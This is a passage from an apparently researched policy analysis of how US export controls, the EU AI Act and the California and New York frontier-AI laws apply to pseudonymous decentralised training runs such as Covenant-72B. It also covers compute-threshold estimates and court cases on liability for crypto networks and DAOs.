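The rule does contain a duty to investigate customers. BIS states that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on the companies they serve and check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those companies, even indirectly. It presents this as part of complying with the licence requirement. A data centre can't tell whether it needs a licence without investigating its customers.

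This is a narrower inquiry than the one Commerce proposed in 2024. The draft would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, while the November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and who its ultimate parent is. A data centre has completed the inquiry once it is satisfied that a customer is a Brazilian company with Brazilian owners, whatever the customer does with the chips. BIS's summary does not list documents to collect, and the duty it describes does not include reporting training runs.

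The rule is hard to apply to individuals, who have a nationality and a home but no headquarters or parent company. If a programmer in Shanghai rents a server in Thailand in her own name, it is unclear from the wording whether she counts as an "entity headquartered in" China. BIS could reasonably reply that ignoring individuals would let companies rent through their staff, and the words "to or for" and "direct or indirect" seem meant to cover such arrangements. But someone would have to show that she was renting on a company's behalf, which is hard to do from a wallet address.

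How much a data centre needs to know about its smallest customers depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to their combined computing. BIS's summary is ambiguous, referring to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each company separately, a data centre can safely ignore anyone renting a few servers. If it applies to all D:5 and Macau customers combined, 42 of them with eight B200s each would exceed it, and the operator would need to know roughly what share of its small customers were Chinese-owned. Morrison Foerster seems to assume the combined reading, since it suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing for these customers separate from the rest. That reading would give data centres more reason to question a customer who gives no company name.

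### A bill to control remote access itself

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, onward shipments and transfers, so § 744.24 regulates renting by controlling the chips' movement or a later change in their use. Wiley Rein observes that the rule does not entirely overturn BIS's 2009 position, though it narrows it considerably.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could control remote access to a chip as such. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate appears not to have passed it. The bill would matter most for data centres in the United States, where a foreign customer can use a chip that never leaves the country. It would not by itself make any cloud company check a customer's identity, because BIS would first have to use the new power to write another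 rule.

Critics have objected that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. For training networks, that definition could determine whether the law covers someone who rents out one server through a website. Like Amazon, that person sells access to a remote machine, but one machine in a rented rack differs from the large shared pool of computers that "cloud" usually means.

### Three contributors to one run

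Suppose three people join the same open run, each with eight B200s and each identified to the network only by a wallet address. One owns her server, another rents his from a large American cloud company, and the third rents hers through a peer-to-peer marketplace, a website where owners list machines for strangers to rent.

Nobody has to identify the server's owner when she starts training. The last check on her, if there was one, took place when she bought the server. If she bought it in the United States from an American dealer, the sale was not an export, and none of the export rules described here required the dealer to look into her. If she lives in Singapore, the seller now needs a licence to send her the server, which would let BIS see who the buyer was, unless she buys through a company with American headquarters. If her company had a Chinese parent, the seller would have needed a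 licence even before November, wherever she was.

These checks record who bought the server but not what she did with it. If she bought it in 2025 and joined a training run in 2027, BIS would have no reason to connect the two. She could also sell it, and a private sale in a country that requires no licence for such transfers might leave no official record. Cloudflare, which holds her storage account, may be the only company with current information about her, but the 2024 draft that might have made it verify her identity is not in force.

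The cloud customer is easier to find because his provider has an account, a payment method and a record of when he used the server. But no general rule requires the provider to check that the name on the account is real. Sanctions law forbids American companies to deal with people on the Treasury Department's lists, so the provider has a strong reason to ask for a name and check it against those lists. BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 that certain providers may need a licence if they know that a model they help to train for a company in a D:5 country will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A customer training an openly published language model would be unlikely to raise that suspicion.

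The location of the rented server matters more than the nationality of the cloud company. If a contributor rents a server in Ohio, § 744.24 seems not to apply. If the server is in the same company's data centre in Malaysia, the rule does apply, and the company has to carry out due diligence on the customer's ownership. The inquiry ends there unless the contributor works for a Chinese-owned firm. Because the company is headquartered in the United States, it doesn't need the separate licence for shipping chips to Malaysia, but it still has to comply with § 744.24. Under the 2024 draft, the provider would have had to establish whether the contributor was American and verify his identity only if he was foreign.

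When a customer rents a machine through a marketplace, it is hard to say who the provider is. One person owns the machine, while the website's operator advertises it, passes on the payment and may supply the software that gives the customer access. Under the 2024 draft, both the owner and the operator might have been offering an IaaS product. Read literally, the draft would have required an American student who rented out one server to write her own customer identification programme. The operator was better placed to run the checks, but could have argued that it only introduced the parties and provided no computing itself.

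The November rule has a similar difficulty because it places the duty to get a licence on the owner or operator of the data centre, or another party making the transfer. A marketplace may not own or operate any machines. The person who does own one may keep it in an office, and it is unclear whether BIS would call that a data centre. Either way, eight chips are so far below the limit that the owner would not need a licence to rent them to this customer, wherever she came from. If the marketplace accepts an email address and a payment in tokens, the customer may rent the chips without giving anyone in the chain her legal name, and no one would clearly have broken a rule.

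A customer could hire much more computing power across a whole marketplace than from any single machine owner. Gensyn's marketplace, for instance, had a reported capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s at its launch. A Chinese company that hired about 15% of that would be using more than 12,000,000 TPP. Each machine owner would see only a small part of this use, and the company could spread its orders over many wallets. It is unclear whether the rule's reference to indirect access would cover this arrangement, and whether BIS would treat a marketplace as the operator of machines that belong to other people.

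### Measuring a run against 12 million TPP

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number being processed, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. The speed is for ordinary, dense arithmetic, which is half the figure that manufacturers often advertise for favourable cases. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves and the result is the same. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. An H200 has the same processing speed, so it falls under the 21,000 limit that BIS set in January for chips going to China.

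One contributor's eight B200s therefore amount to 288,000 TPP. The table applies the same arithmetic to whole runs, as if every machine counted towards one total and all the computing went to a company the rule covers.

| Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Share of the 12,000,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| One Covenant-72B contributor (8 B200s) | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| INTELLECT-1 at its largest (112 H100s) | 1.8 million | 15% |
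| Covenant-72B, a full round of 20 contributors | 5.8 million | 48% |
| Covenant-72B, average of 24.4 active contributors | 7.0 million | 59% |
| Covenant-72B, all 70 known UIDs at once | 20.2 million | 168% |

Even on these unfavourable assumptions, a full round of Covenant-72B comes to less than half the limit of 12 million. The figure is approximate because some contributors used more than eight chips, but the contributors in a round would have needed more than twice the standard equipment on average to exceed the limit. The last line of the table covers all 70 UIDs that contributed over the whole run. They were never all active at the same time, so adding them together would greatly overstate the capacity in use.

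TPP measures speed, so this limit doesn't cap total computation as a FLOP threshold would. A company that stays below 12 million TPP, which allows it 333 B200s, can keep training indefinitely. At the pace Covenant-72B's contributors achieved, that many chips would repeat the run's entire computation in about a month and could do 11 times as much in a year. A small permissionless run is therefore well within what BIS now lets even a Chinese company rent abroad without a licence.

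BIS has nonetheless set the limit low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, exempted small purchases. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the exemption's ceiling as 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, an amount the exemption treated as no significant risk to national security. The new limit is less than half the old one, although the old limit applied to chips bought in a year and the new one applies to capacity that certain customers can use. BIS formally abolished the older rule in the same document that introduced the new limit.

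Larger models would change the result, because in Covenant-72B's design each contributor needs more equipment as the model grows. At the same ratio of chips to parameters, the trillion-parameter model promised for Subnet 3 would need about 111 B200s per contributor. Each contributor would use a third of the limit, and four together would exceed it. A design such as IOTA's, which gives each machine only part of the model, could reach the same total with thousands of small contributors.

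### Whether a training network is a set of linked data centres

The contributors' computing capacity can be added together only if the law treats their machines as a unit. Section 744.24 counts the capacity of a single data centre or of "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers are facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

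Parts of that description fit a training network well. Covenant-72B's contributors kept synchronising their copies of the model, which resembles replicating data, and each trained on different text, which divides the workload. Together they produced one model, which BIS could call a unified whole.

The rest fits the network poorly. No contributor could run a program on another's chips, and when one dropped out, the network did not move the unfinished work to someone else's machine. The contributors also had no common owner. Morrison Foerster discuss the term as a concern for companies that operate several sites, which is its most natural use. Such a company can see how much capacity it has and who is using it, but nobody can see this for a permissionless run. If "linked" implies a shared operator, each contributor is counted separately, at 2.4% of the limit, and the rule would not apply to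 a run of this design until individual contributors were more than 40 times larger.

Section 744.24 concerns the customer, the company that the data centre's chips are working for. A contributor who rents a server is the customer, and she may be pseudonymous. Once she uses the server in a training run, she becomes a supplier, and the nearest thing to a customer is the run organiser. Covenant AI could never log in to her machine and use it, but it received her updates and shared in a finished model that anyone could download. Neither BIS nor a court appears to have decided whether that amounts to indirect access, or to computing "for" the organiser.

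If it does, the consequences for an open run would depend on where the organiser is headquartered, which is often public knowledge. None of the 5.8 million TPP would count unless Covenant AI had a parent company in China or another listed country. If a Chinese company organised the same run, the contributors and whoever supplied their chips would have a duty to ask questions. A contributor outside the United States would then have to work out whether the whole run was over the limit, although she could count only the active UIDs on the ledger and not the chips behind them.

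## What the reporting rules for model developers cover

A government that can't find contributors through their cloud companies can still look for the model's developer. Covenant-72B's developer is easy to identify because Covenant AI published the model under its own name. The company has a few duties under the EU's AI Act. It has none under the main American laws because they apply only to models trained with at least about 200 times as much computation. The contributors' anonymity did not affect these duties, but anonymity would matter more in a much larger run whose organiser was also unknown.

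### The size of the run

Of the roughly six operations that training takes per parameter for each token, about two run the model forward to make a prediction and four work backward to find out how to adjust the parameters. Lidin and colleagues give the model's exact size as 72,747,327,488 parameters, so the estimate is:

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind courts. The Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%. For Covenant-72B, an error of that size would put the total between 3.4 and 6.2 × 10²³, and no legal threshold falls in that range.

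The Commission also allows a second method, which multiplies together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A company that trains in its own data centre can read all four numbers from its records. Covenant AI never saw the contributors' machines, so it could use only the first method.

It is less clear how to count wasted work. The validator rejected about three in ten of the contributors' updates, and the figure of 1.1 trillion tokens appears to leave them out. Including them would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³. For an ordinary model, the European Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which excludes rejected updates. For the most powerful models, it uses a broader total that includes computation used to generate artificial training examples that developers later threw away, but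 not failed experiments. Rejected updates resemble both, and whether they count could determine whether the stricter duties apply to a run close to the threshold.

When a developer creates a model by averaging several sets of parameters, the Commission requires the total training compute to include the compute used to train all of them. An organiser therefore cannot reduce the total by treating each contributor's copy as a separate model. Covenant-72B's training rounds used a compressed form of this averaging.

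| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Covenant-72B's total compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ (indicative) | 4.8 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 4.8% |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 0.48% |

### What the EU requires of an open model

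The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes the test but does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, is exempt. Covenant-72B was trained on general web text and can answer questions about mathematics, science and programming, so it would be hard to call narrow. Of the earlier training runs over the internet, Psyche's Consilience also used more than 10²³ FLOP, while INTELLECT-1 and Templar used less.

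A company that provides a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless they pose systemic risk, but their providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the Commission, these two duties remain because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind it.

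Covenant-72B seems to qualify for the exemption. Covenant AI published the model's parameters and architecture and released it under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The exemption also requires that the provider not make money from access to the model. Bittensor paid contributors in tokens with a market value, but the Commission's examples of monetisation involve charging users, showing them advertisements or collecting their personal data, not paying the people who train a model.

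Both remaining duties concern the training data, which Covenant AI chose. Lidin and colleagues report that about 1.09 trillion tokens came from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and another 14.2 billion from a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. A company with this information can write a summary of the data without knowing any contributor's name.

The organisers of Teutonic would find this much harder, because its contributors choose their own text. It is also unclear whether the duty applies, because a model the size of Teutonic-I passes 10²³ FLOP after about 1.9 trillion tokens, and nobody knows how many tokens its contributors used.

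These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market had two more years to comply, but Covenant AI began training in September 2025, so it gets no extension. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may still struggle to reach open-model providers based outside Europe, since the exemption also removes their duty to have a representative in Europe.

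### What would change at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The open-source exemption does not apply to such a model, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers it just as powerful.

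The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's drafters expected developers to know this early because they reserve computing power in advance. The organiser of a permissionless run doesn't reserve computing power and can't be sure how many contributors will join. The problem is manageable because the Commission tells providers whose first estimate is under the threshold to keep tracking their total computing use during training, and Covenant AI tracked its token count anyway.

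Security would be a more serious difficulty. The Commission treats a breach in which someone takes the model's parameters as a serious incident. In Covenant-72B, every contributor kept a complete copy of the model, and anyone with the hardware could contribute. Strangers would therefore have had the model before anyone had finished testing it, even if the organiser meant to publish the parameters eventually and might argue that there was nothing to steal. A pipeline design such as IOTA's would reduce the risk, since each contributor holds only some of the layers.

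### American laws start at 10²⁶

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model that includes a way to contact the developer, the release date and the intended uses. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

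Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these developers. A start-up that organised an open run of 10²⁶ operations would have to publish the short report, but would not face those penalties if it didn't.

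New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025, and the amended version is dated 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the short report among the duties of every frontier developer, whatever its size. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California.

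Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment changed the basis for defining a large developer from computing to revenue. This happens to favour open networks. A conventional company needs a lot of money to train at this scale, so its revenue is some guide to its importance. In an open run, a small company can direct machines that the contributors pay for.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. One contributor with a server in Brooklyn might be enough to bring a model under the act, although the network's ledger would not show where the server was.

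No federal law requires developers to report training runs below 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that Trump revoked, had set its general reporting threshold for training runs at the same level. In March 2026, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* described the states as regulating "in the absence of federal legislation", and Congress appears to have passed no such law since.

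### When the organiser has a name

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark". Posting a model on a public website for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. The model can be free, but the release has to be part of a commercial activity.

Covenant AI fits this definition well. It designed the run, chose the data, did the final fine-tuning and named the model after itself. Arguing that strangers developed the model would hardly help it, because a company that has others develop a model for it is also a provider. The release looks commercial too, since Covenant AI is a business and ran the project on a network that pays out tradable tokens. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, but it is still the company that put the model on the market.

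When different people or organisations develop a model for a collaborative or consortium, the European Commission says that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", though the group itself might be the provider, depending on the case. The Commission does not look first to individual contributors. A contributor who took part in every round of Covenant-72B did about one-seventeenth of the training, and the Commission would probably not require her to write a copyright policy, so it does not need her name to enforce these duties.

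California's definition is harder to apply to an open run. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Covenant AI would clearly have initiated the training of a larger model built in the same way. But the person must also have "used", or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and in an open run the organiser's own machines do almost none of the work. A court could reasonably decide that an organiser uses the computing it directs and rewards. If the court read "used" more narrowly, neither the organiser nor the contributors would be frontier developers, because 20 equal contributors to a run of 10²⁶ operations would each have used only a twentieth of that amount.

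The California Legislature did not define "person" in the new chapter or include wording about groups acting together, so it is uncertain whether a court could add the contributors' shares together. However, the Legislature instructed courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours holding the organiser responsible.

New York copied California's definition of a frontier developer but added a definition of "person". In the Assembly's text of the amendment, the term covers individuals, companies, joint ventures, associations and any other "group of persons acting in concert". Such a group can reach 10²⁶ operations collectively even when no member comes close alone.

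It is debatable whether contributors to an open run act in concert. They work on one model, follow a common timetable and combine their results about every 21 minutes. But they may never have communicated except through software, and each may care only about being paid. Lawyers usually expect a common plan before they call people's actions concerted. A contributor who knowingly joins a project to train a particular model has a weaker defence than someone who rents out a machine without knowing what it will run.

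### When nobody claims to be the organiser

Suppose someone posts training software under a pseudonym and then disappears. Validators jointly choose which updates to accept, contributors pass the latest version of the model directly to one another, and no company announces the run or publishes the result. Kryś and colleagues describe the technical basis for such a network, in which machines can admit newcomers without a central authority's approval and keep running when one fails. They warn that it might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", though no such network existed when they wrote.

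The AI Act is hard to apply here because the people who develop the model may not be the ones who put it on the market. The contributors developed it but did not release it under their own names, and a stranger could copy the finished model to a download site without having helped develop it. The programmer who wrote the software comes closest to having had the model developed, but may have had no part in its release.

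As a fallback, the European Commission could treat the group as the provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", so the group might not need to be a registered company. This would establish who had the duty, but the Commission would still have no one to contact. An order to recall the model would also do little once every contributor had a copy.

A European company that built the model into a product would be much easier to find. The Commission already treats such a company as the model's provider when the original developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU. It could extend this approach to a model that nobody admits to making, although its guidelines do not do so.

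California's word "initiated" could cover the person who publishes the software and starting parameters, which even a run without a manager needs. That person may be known only by a wallet address, so the state would have to identify her before it could apply the law. New York could also treat the contributors as a group. In both states, civil penalties would still depend on revenue of more than $500 million, and the state is unlikely to be able to show that a group with no company and no accounts has that much.

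Teutonic lies between these two cases. Jacob Steeves publicly announced the project, but accounts called dendriteholdings and greyAll published the descriptions of its models. If Teutonic-I is large enough to count as general-purpose, the Commission would have to decide whether the coordinator was Steeves, the holder of one of those accounts or the group as a whole. The Commission would need to investigate, but it would have far more to start from than with an anonymous posting.

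### Starting from somebody else's model

An open network can also avoid most of the computation by improving a model that a large company has already released. Epoch AI reports that, for INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to further train QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues think this kind of training particularly suits networks with slow connections.

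The European Commission generally treats someone who modifies another developer's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If a network modified an open model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, it could use as much computation as Covenant-72B did in total and still use less than 5% of the original amount. The network would not normally become a provider, even if it made the model considerably more dangerous. The original company would keep its own duties, but the Commission doesn't expect it to foresee every change that others make. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and in principle the test is whether the model's abilities or risks have changed significantly.

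A series of small modifications, such as those behind Teutonic's 203 changes of leader, creates a similar gap. If the Commission compared each version only with the one before it, every winner could stay below the one-third threshold even if together they did more training than the first model had received. The Commission could avoid this by treating all the winners as working on behalf of one coordinator, since it regards work done on a coordinator's behalf as part of the same model's development.

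California's law is harder to apply to these cases. It counts both the original training and any later changes towards a frontier model's computation, so a lightly modified version of a model above 10²⁶ operations is also above that threshold. But whoever modified the model may not have "used" that much computing power, and the law is unclear about whether the original developer's share counts towards the total.

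### How soon an open run could cross the thresholds

Epoch AI based its estimate of 20-fold growth a year on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020 in the computation used in decentralised training. If that rate had continued from March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues reported Covenant-72B, the time to reach a threshold *T* would be:

years = log(*T* / 4.8 × 10²³) / log 20

This gives 1.0 years for the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 1.8 years for the American threshold of 10²⁶. An open run would reach the EU threshold in about March 2027 and the American one around the end of that year.

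Growth already seems to be falling behind this schedule. On the trend, a run would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, but no completed permissionless run is known to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's trend also includes whitelisted runs, one of which might have used more. Covenant-72B itself was not much of an advance on the trend, since Epoch AI had estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

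The early growth was also easier. A 600,000-fold increase to the top of that range implies a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one B200 working at the pace of Covenant-72B's contributors could perform in half an hour. Projects could grow quickly from there with a few ordinary servers, but the next 20-fold increase needs hundreds of expensive ones.

Covenant-72B's published settings imply that a full round ran at about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. (Epoch AI gives 9 × 10¹⁷ for the network, which seems too high because the entire run would then have taken six days.) At the actual rate per contributor, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 contributors with eight B200s each, and renting their servers would cost about $34 million at mid-2026 prices. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 2,900 contributors and $340 million, whereas Covenant AI had trouble filling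 20 places.

Strangers have pooled much more hardware than this in older projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the American one. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, so the speeds are not directly comparable. Home computers would also be of little use in a training run that needs eight B200s per contributor.

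Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This shows how much people will invest in a network when its tokens are valuable enough, but not that a training network's tokens will be that valuable.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs could grow by 50 to 5,000 times and that the current growth rate of 20-fold a year could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at that rate a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Growth would therefore have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests. A 50-fold increase would still take an open run past 10²⁵, but not to 10²⁶.

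Internet speed is probably a weaker reason for doubt. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil argues that slow and unreliable connections make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Epoch AI disagrees. It calculates that stronger compression would have allowed a run 64 times the size of INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. Exchanging updates while training continued could make the run four times larger still, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though nobody has tested these methods together at that scale.

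The thresholds may also change before an open run reaches them. The Commission can adjust the EU's figure as technology changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The California Legislature has acknowledged that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

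## Who courts and regulators have held responsible for crypto networks

No court appears to have ruled on a training network whose contributors join by wallet address. But courts have heard the argument that nobody is in charge of a crypto network, mostly in disputes over trading and money laundering. They have usually let the case go ahead against someone, either because that person could change how the network operated or because a group seemed to be running it together for profit. The argument succeeded in one major case, which involved code that nobody could alter. Covenant AI would have trouble making the same argument because it adjusted Covenant-72B throughout the training run.

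### Token holders as an association

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run shared software and spend shared money. Many DAOs have no registered company. In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the Ooki DAO, whose software let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. The CFTC argued that only registered firms may offer this service, and that the DAO had failed to identify its customers as such firms must.

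bZeroX, the company that built the software, had handed control to the DAO a year earlier. According to the CFTC's complaint, bZeroX co-founder Kyle Kistner told users that when regulators asked for compliance there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The company and its two founders settled for $250,000. The DAO never appeared in court, but several crypto groups filed arguments against the CFTC's approach.

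William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, which under California law is a group of people joined for a common lawful purpose. He let the CFTC deliver the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum, but he also required the agency to serve the two founders, whom it could identify as token holders. In June 2023 he fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close.

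A group can therefore break a duty to identify customers even if it has no legal form and most of its members are pseudonymous. The judgment is a weak precedent, though. The DAO did not defend itself, so Orrick took the CFTC's factual claims as true, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. He also ruled only against the association and did not decide whether any individual holder had to pay.

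The CFTC counted token holders as members if they had voted on how to run the software. By that standard, ordinary contributors to Covenant-72B would not be members, since they trained the model and collected tokens but did not vote on rules. Validators are a closer match because Bittensor combines their scores, weighted by stake, to decide who gets paid.

### Token holders as partners

A partnership is riskier for its members than an association, because each partner can be personally liable for all its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who lost money in a theft from the same trading software sued its token holders for negligence. A federal judge in San Diego let the case proceed. He found it plausible that the holders were partners, since they could vote on how the business ran and share out its assets.

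In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria applied similar reasoning to large investors. Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling an unregistered security. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners whether or not they meant to be. Chhabria held that the complaint plausibly described such a business, with a treasury and paid staff. He kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case but dismissed Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged too little about its part in running Lido.

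Both judges decided only that the claims could go forward if the alleged facts were true, not that anyone was a partner. Even so, Chhabria's treatment of Robot Ventures suggests that owning tokens is not enough to make someone a partner.

An ordinary contributor can also argue that they were paid for work and were not a partner. In California, receiving a share of profits normally creates a presumption of partnership, but not when the money is payment for services as an independent contractor. Covenant-72B's contributors received tokens for updates that a validator had accepted, which looks much more like payment for work than co-ownership. A company that held a large share of the subnet's tokens and helped set its rules would have a weaker defence.

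### Code that nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many users' crypto so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered $455 million through it. Six users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024.

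The case depended on the meaning of "property", because the law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can keep others from using what they own. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in a 2020 procedure that permanently removed everyone's ability to change Tornado Cash's main smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. After that, nobody could stop anyone from using the contracts, so the court concluded that nobody owned them. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

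The ruling interprets one word in a sanctions law, and it would not help Covenant AI much, because the company could change the learning rate or the reward rules whenever it liked. The reasoning fits the finished model better than the training run, since Covenant AI can't recall a model that anyone may download or stop people from using their copies. But the comparison with unowned code is still imperfect, because Covenant AI published the model under a licence, which assumes that it had rights to license.

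### The prosecution of Roman Storm

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that he should have registered the business and relied instead on the claim that he knowingly helped move criminal money.

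The unchangeable contracts did not protect Storm, because prosecutors focused on what he and his partners still ran. Storm and his partners maintained the website through which most people used the mixer, and could change it. yyctrader reports in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* that, at a later hearing on whether to acquit him, the defence argued that it was lawful to build a service that never held its users' money, while prosecutors said he had profited from laundering.

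The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives 26 April 2027 as the new date for Storm's second trial, on the two undecided charges. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had not ruled on the acquittal motion when she set that date in August, and she appears not to have ruled since. If the conviction stands, Storm faces up to five years in prison on that count, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for automated financial services on blockchains, known in the industry as decentralised finance (DeFi).

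The group also filed a brief supporting Storm, warning that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code other people misuse. This seems exaggerated, given how much the prosecution relied on the website. Failla herself dismissed a civil suit against the developers of Uniswap, a crypto exchange protocol, in 2023, and wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the author of code liable for a stranger's misuse of it. The Justice Department has also become more cautious. In August 2025 one of its senior officials said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers do not control users' assets.

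In May 2024, by contrast, a Dutch court sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. It rejected his argument that the software ran by itself, reasoning that he and his colleagues had designed it to work that way. He appealed.

The criminal charges depend on handling money, so they don't apply to someone who only organises a training run. Storm's case is still relevant to an organiser who gives up control of one part of a network but keeps control of another. For example, Covenant AI could have made its reward software impossible to change, but it would still have chosen the training data and published the model.

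### The control test

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tried to state a general rule in its October 2021 guidance. It does not treat a decentralised finance (DeFi) program as a regulated business, because its standards apply to people, not software. But creators, owners and operators who keep "control or sufficient influence" over the service may count as a business that has to identify its customers, even if the arrangement looks decentralised. Relevant signs include power over users' assets or the protocol, a continuing business relationship with users, the ability to set or change parameters, and profit from the service.

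If regulators can't find anyone with enough influence over a service, FATF suggests that a country could require a regulated firm to take part in it. FATF's guidance isn't directly binding, and each country has to write its own law.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been applying similar reasoning to crypto businesses, which will need its authorisation from 25 October 2027. Under the FCA's draft *Cryptoasset Perimeter Guidance* (2026), released for comment in April, an arrangement does not automatically fall outside regulation because it uses smart contracts, a public blockchain or "some elements of decentralisation". Officials would look for an "identifiable person" who carries on the regulated activity in the UK as part of a business. They would consider who operates or maintains the service, sets its key parameters, controls important aspects of how it functions, and receives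 fees or another commercial benefit.

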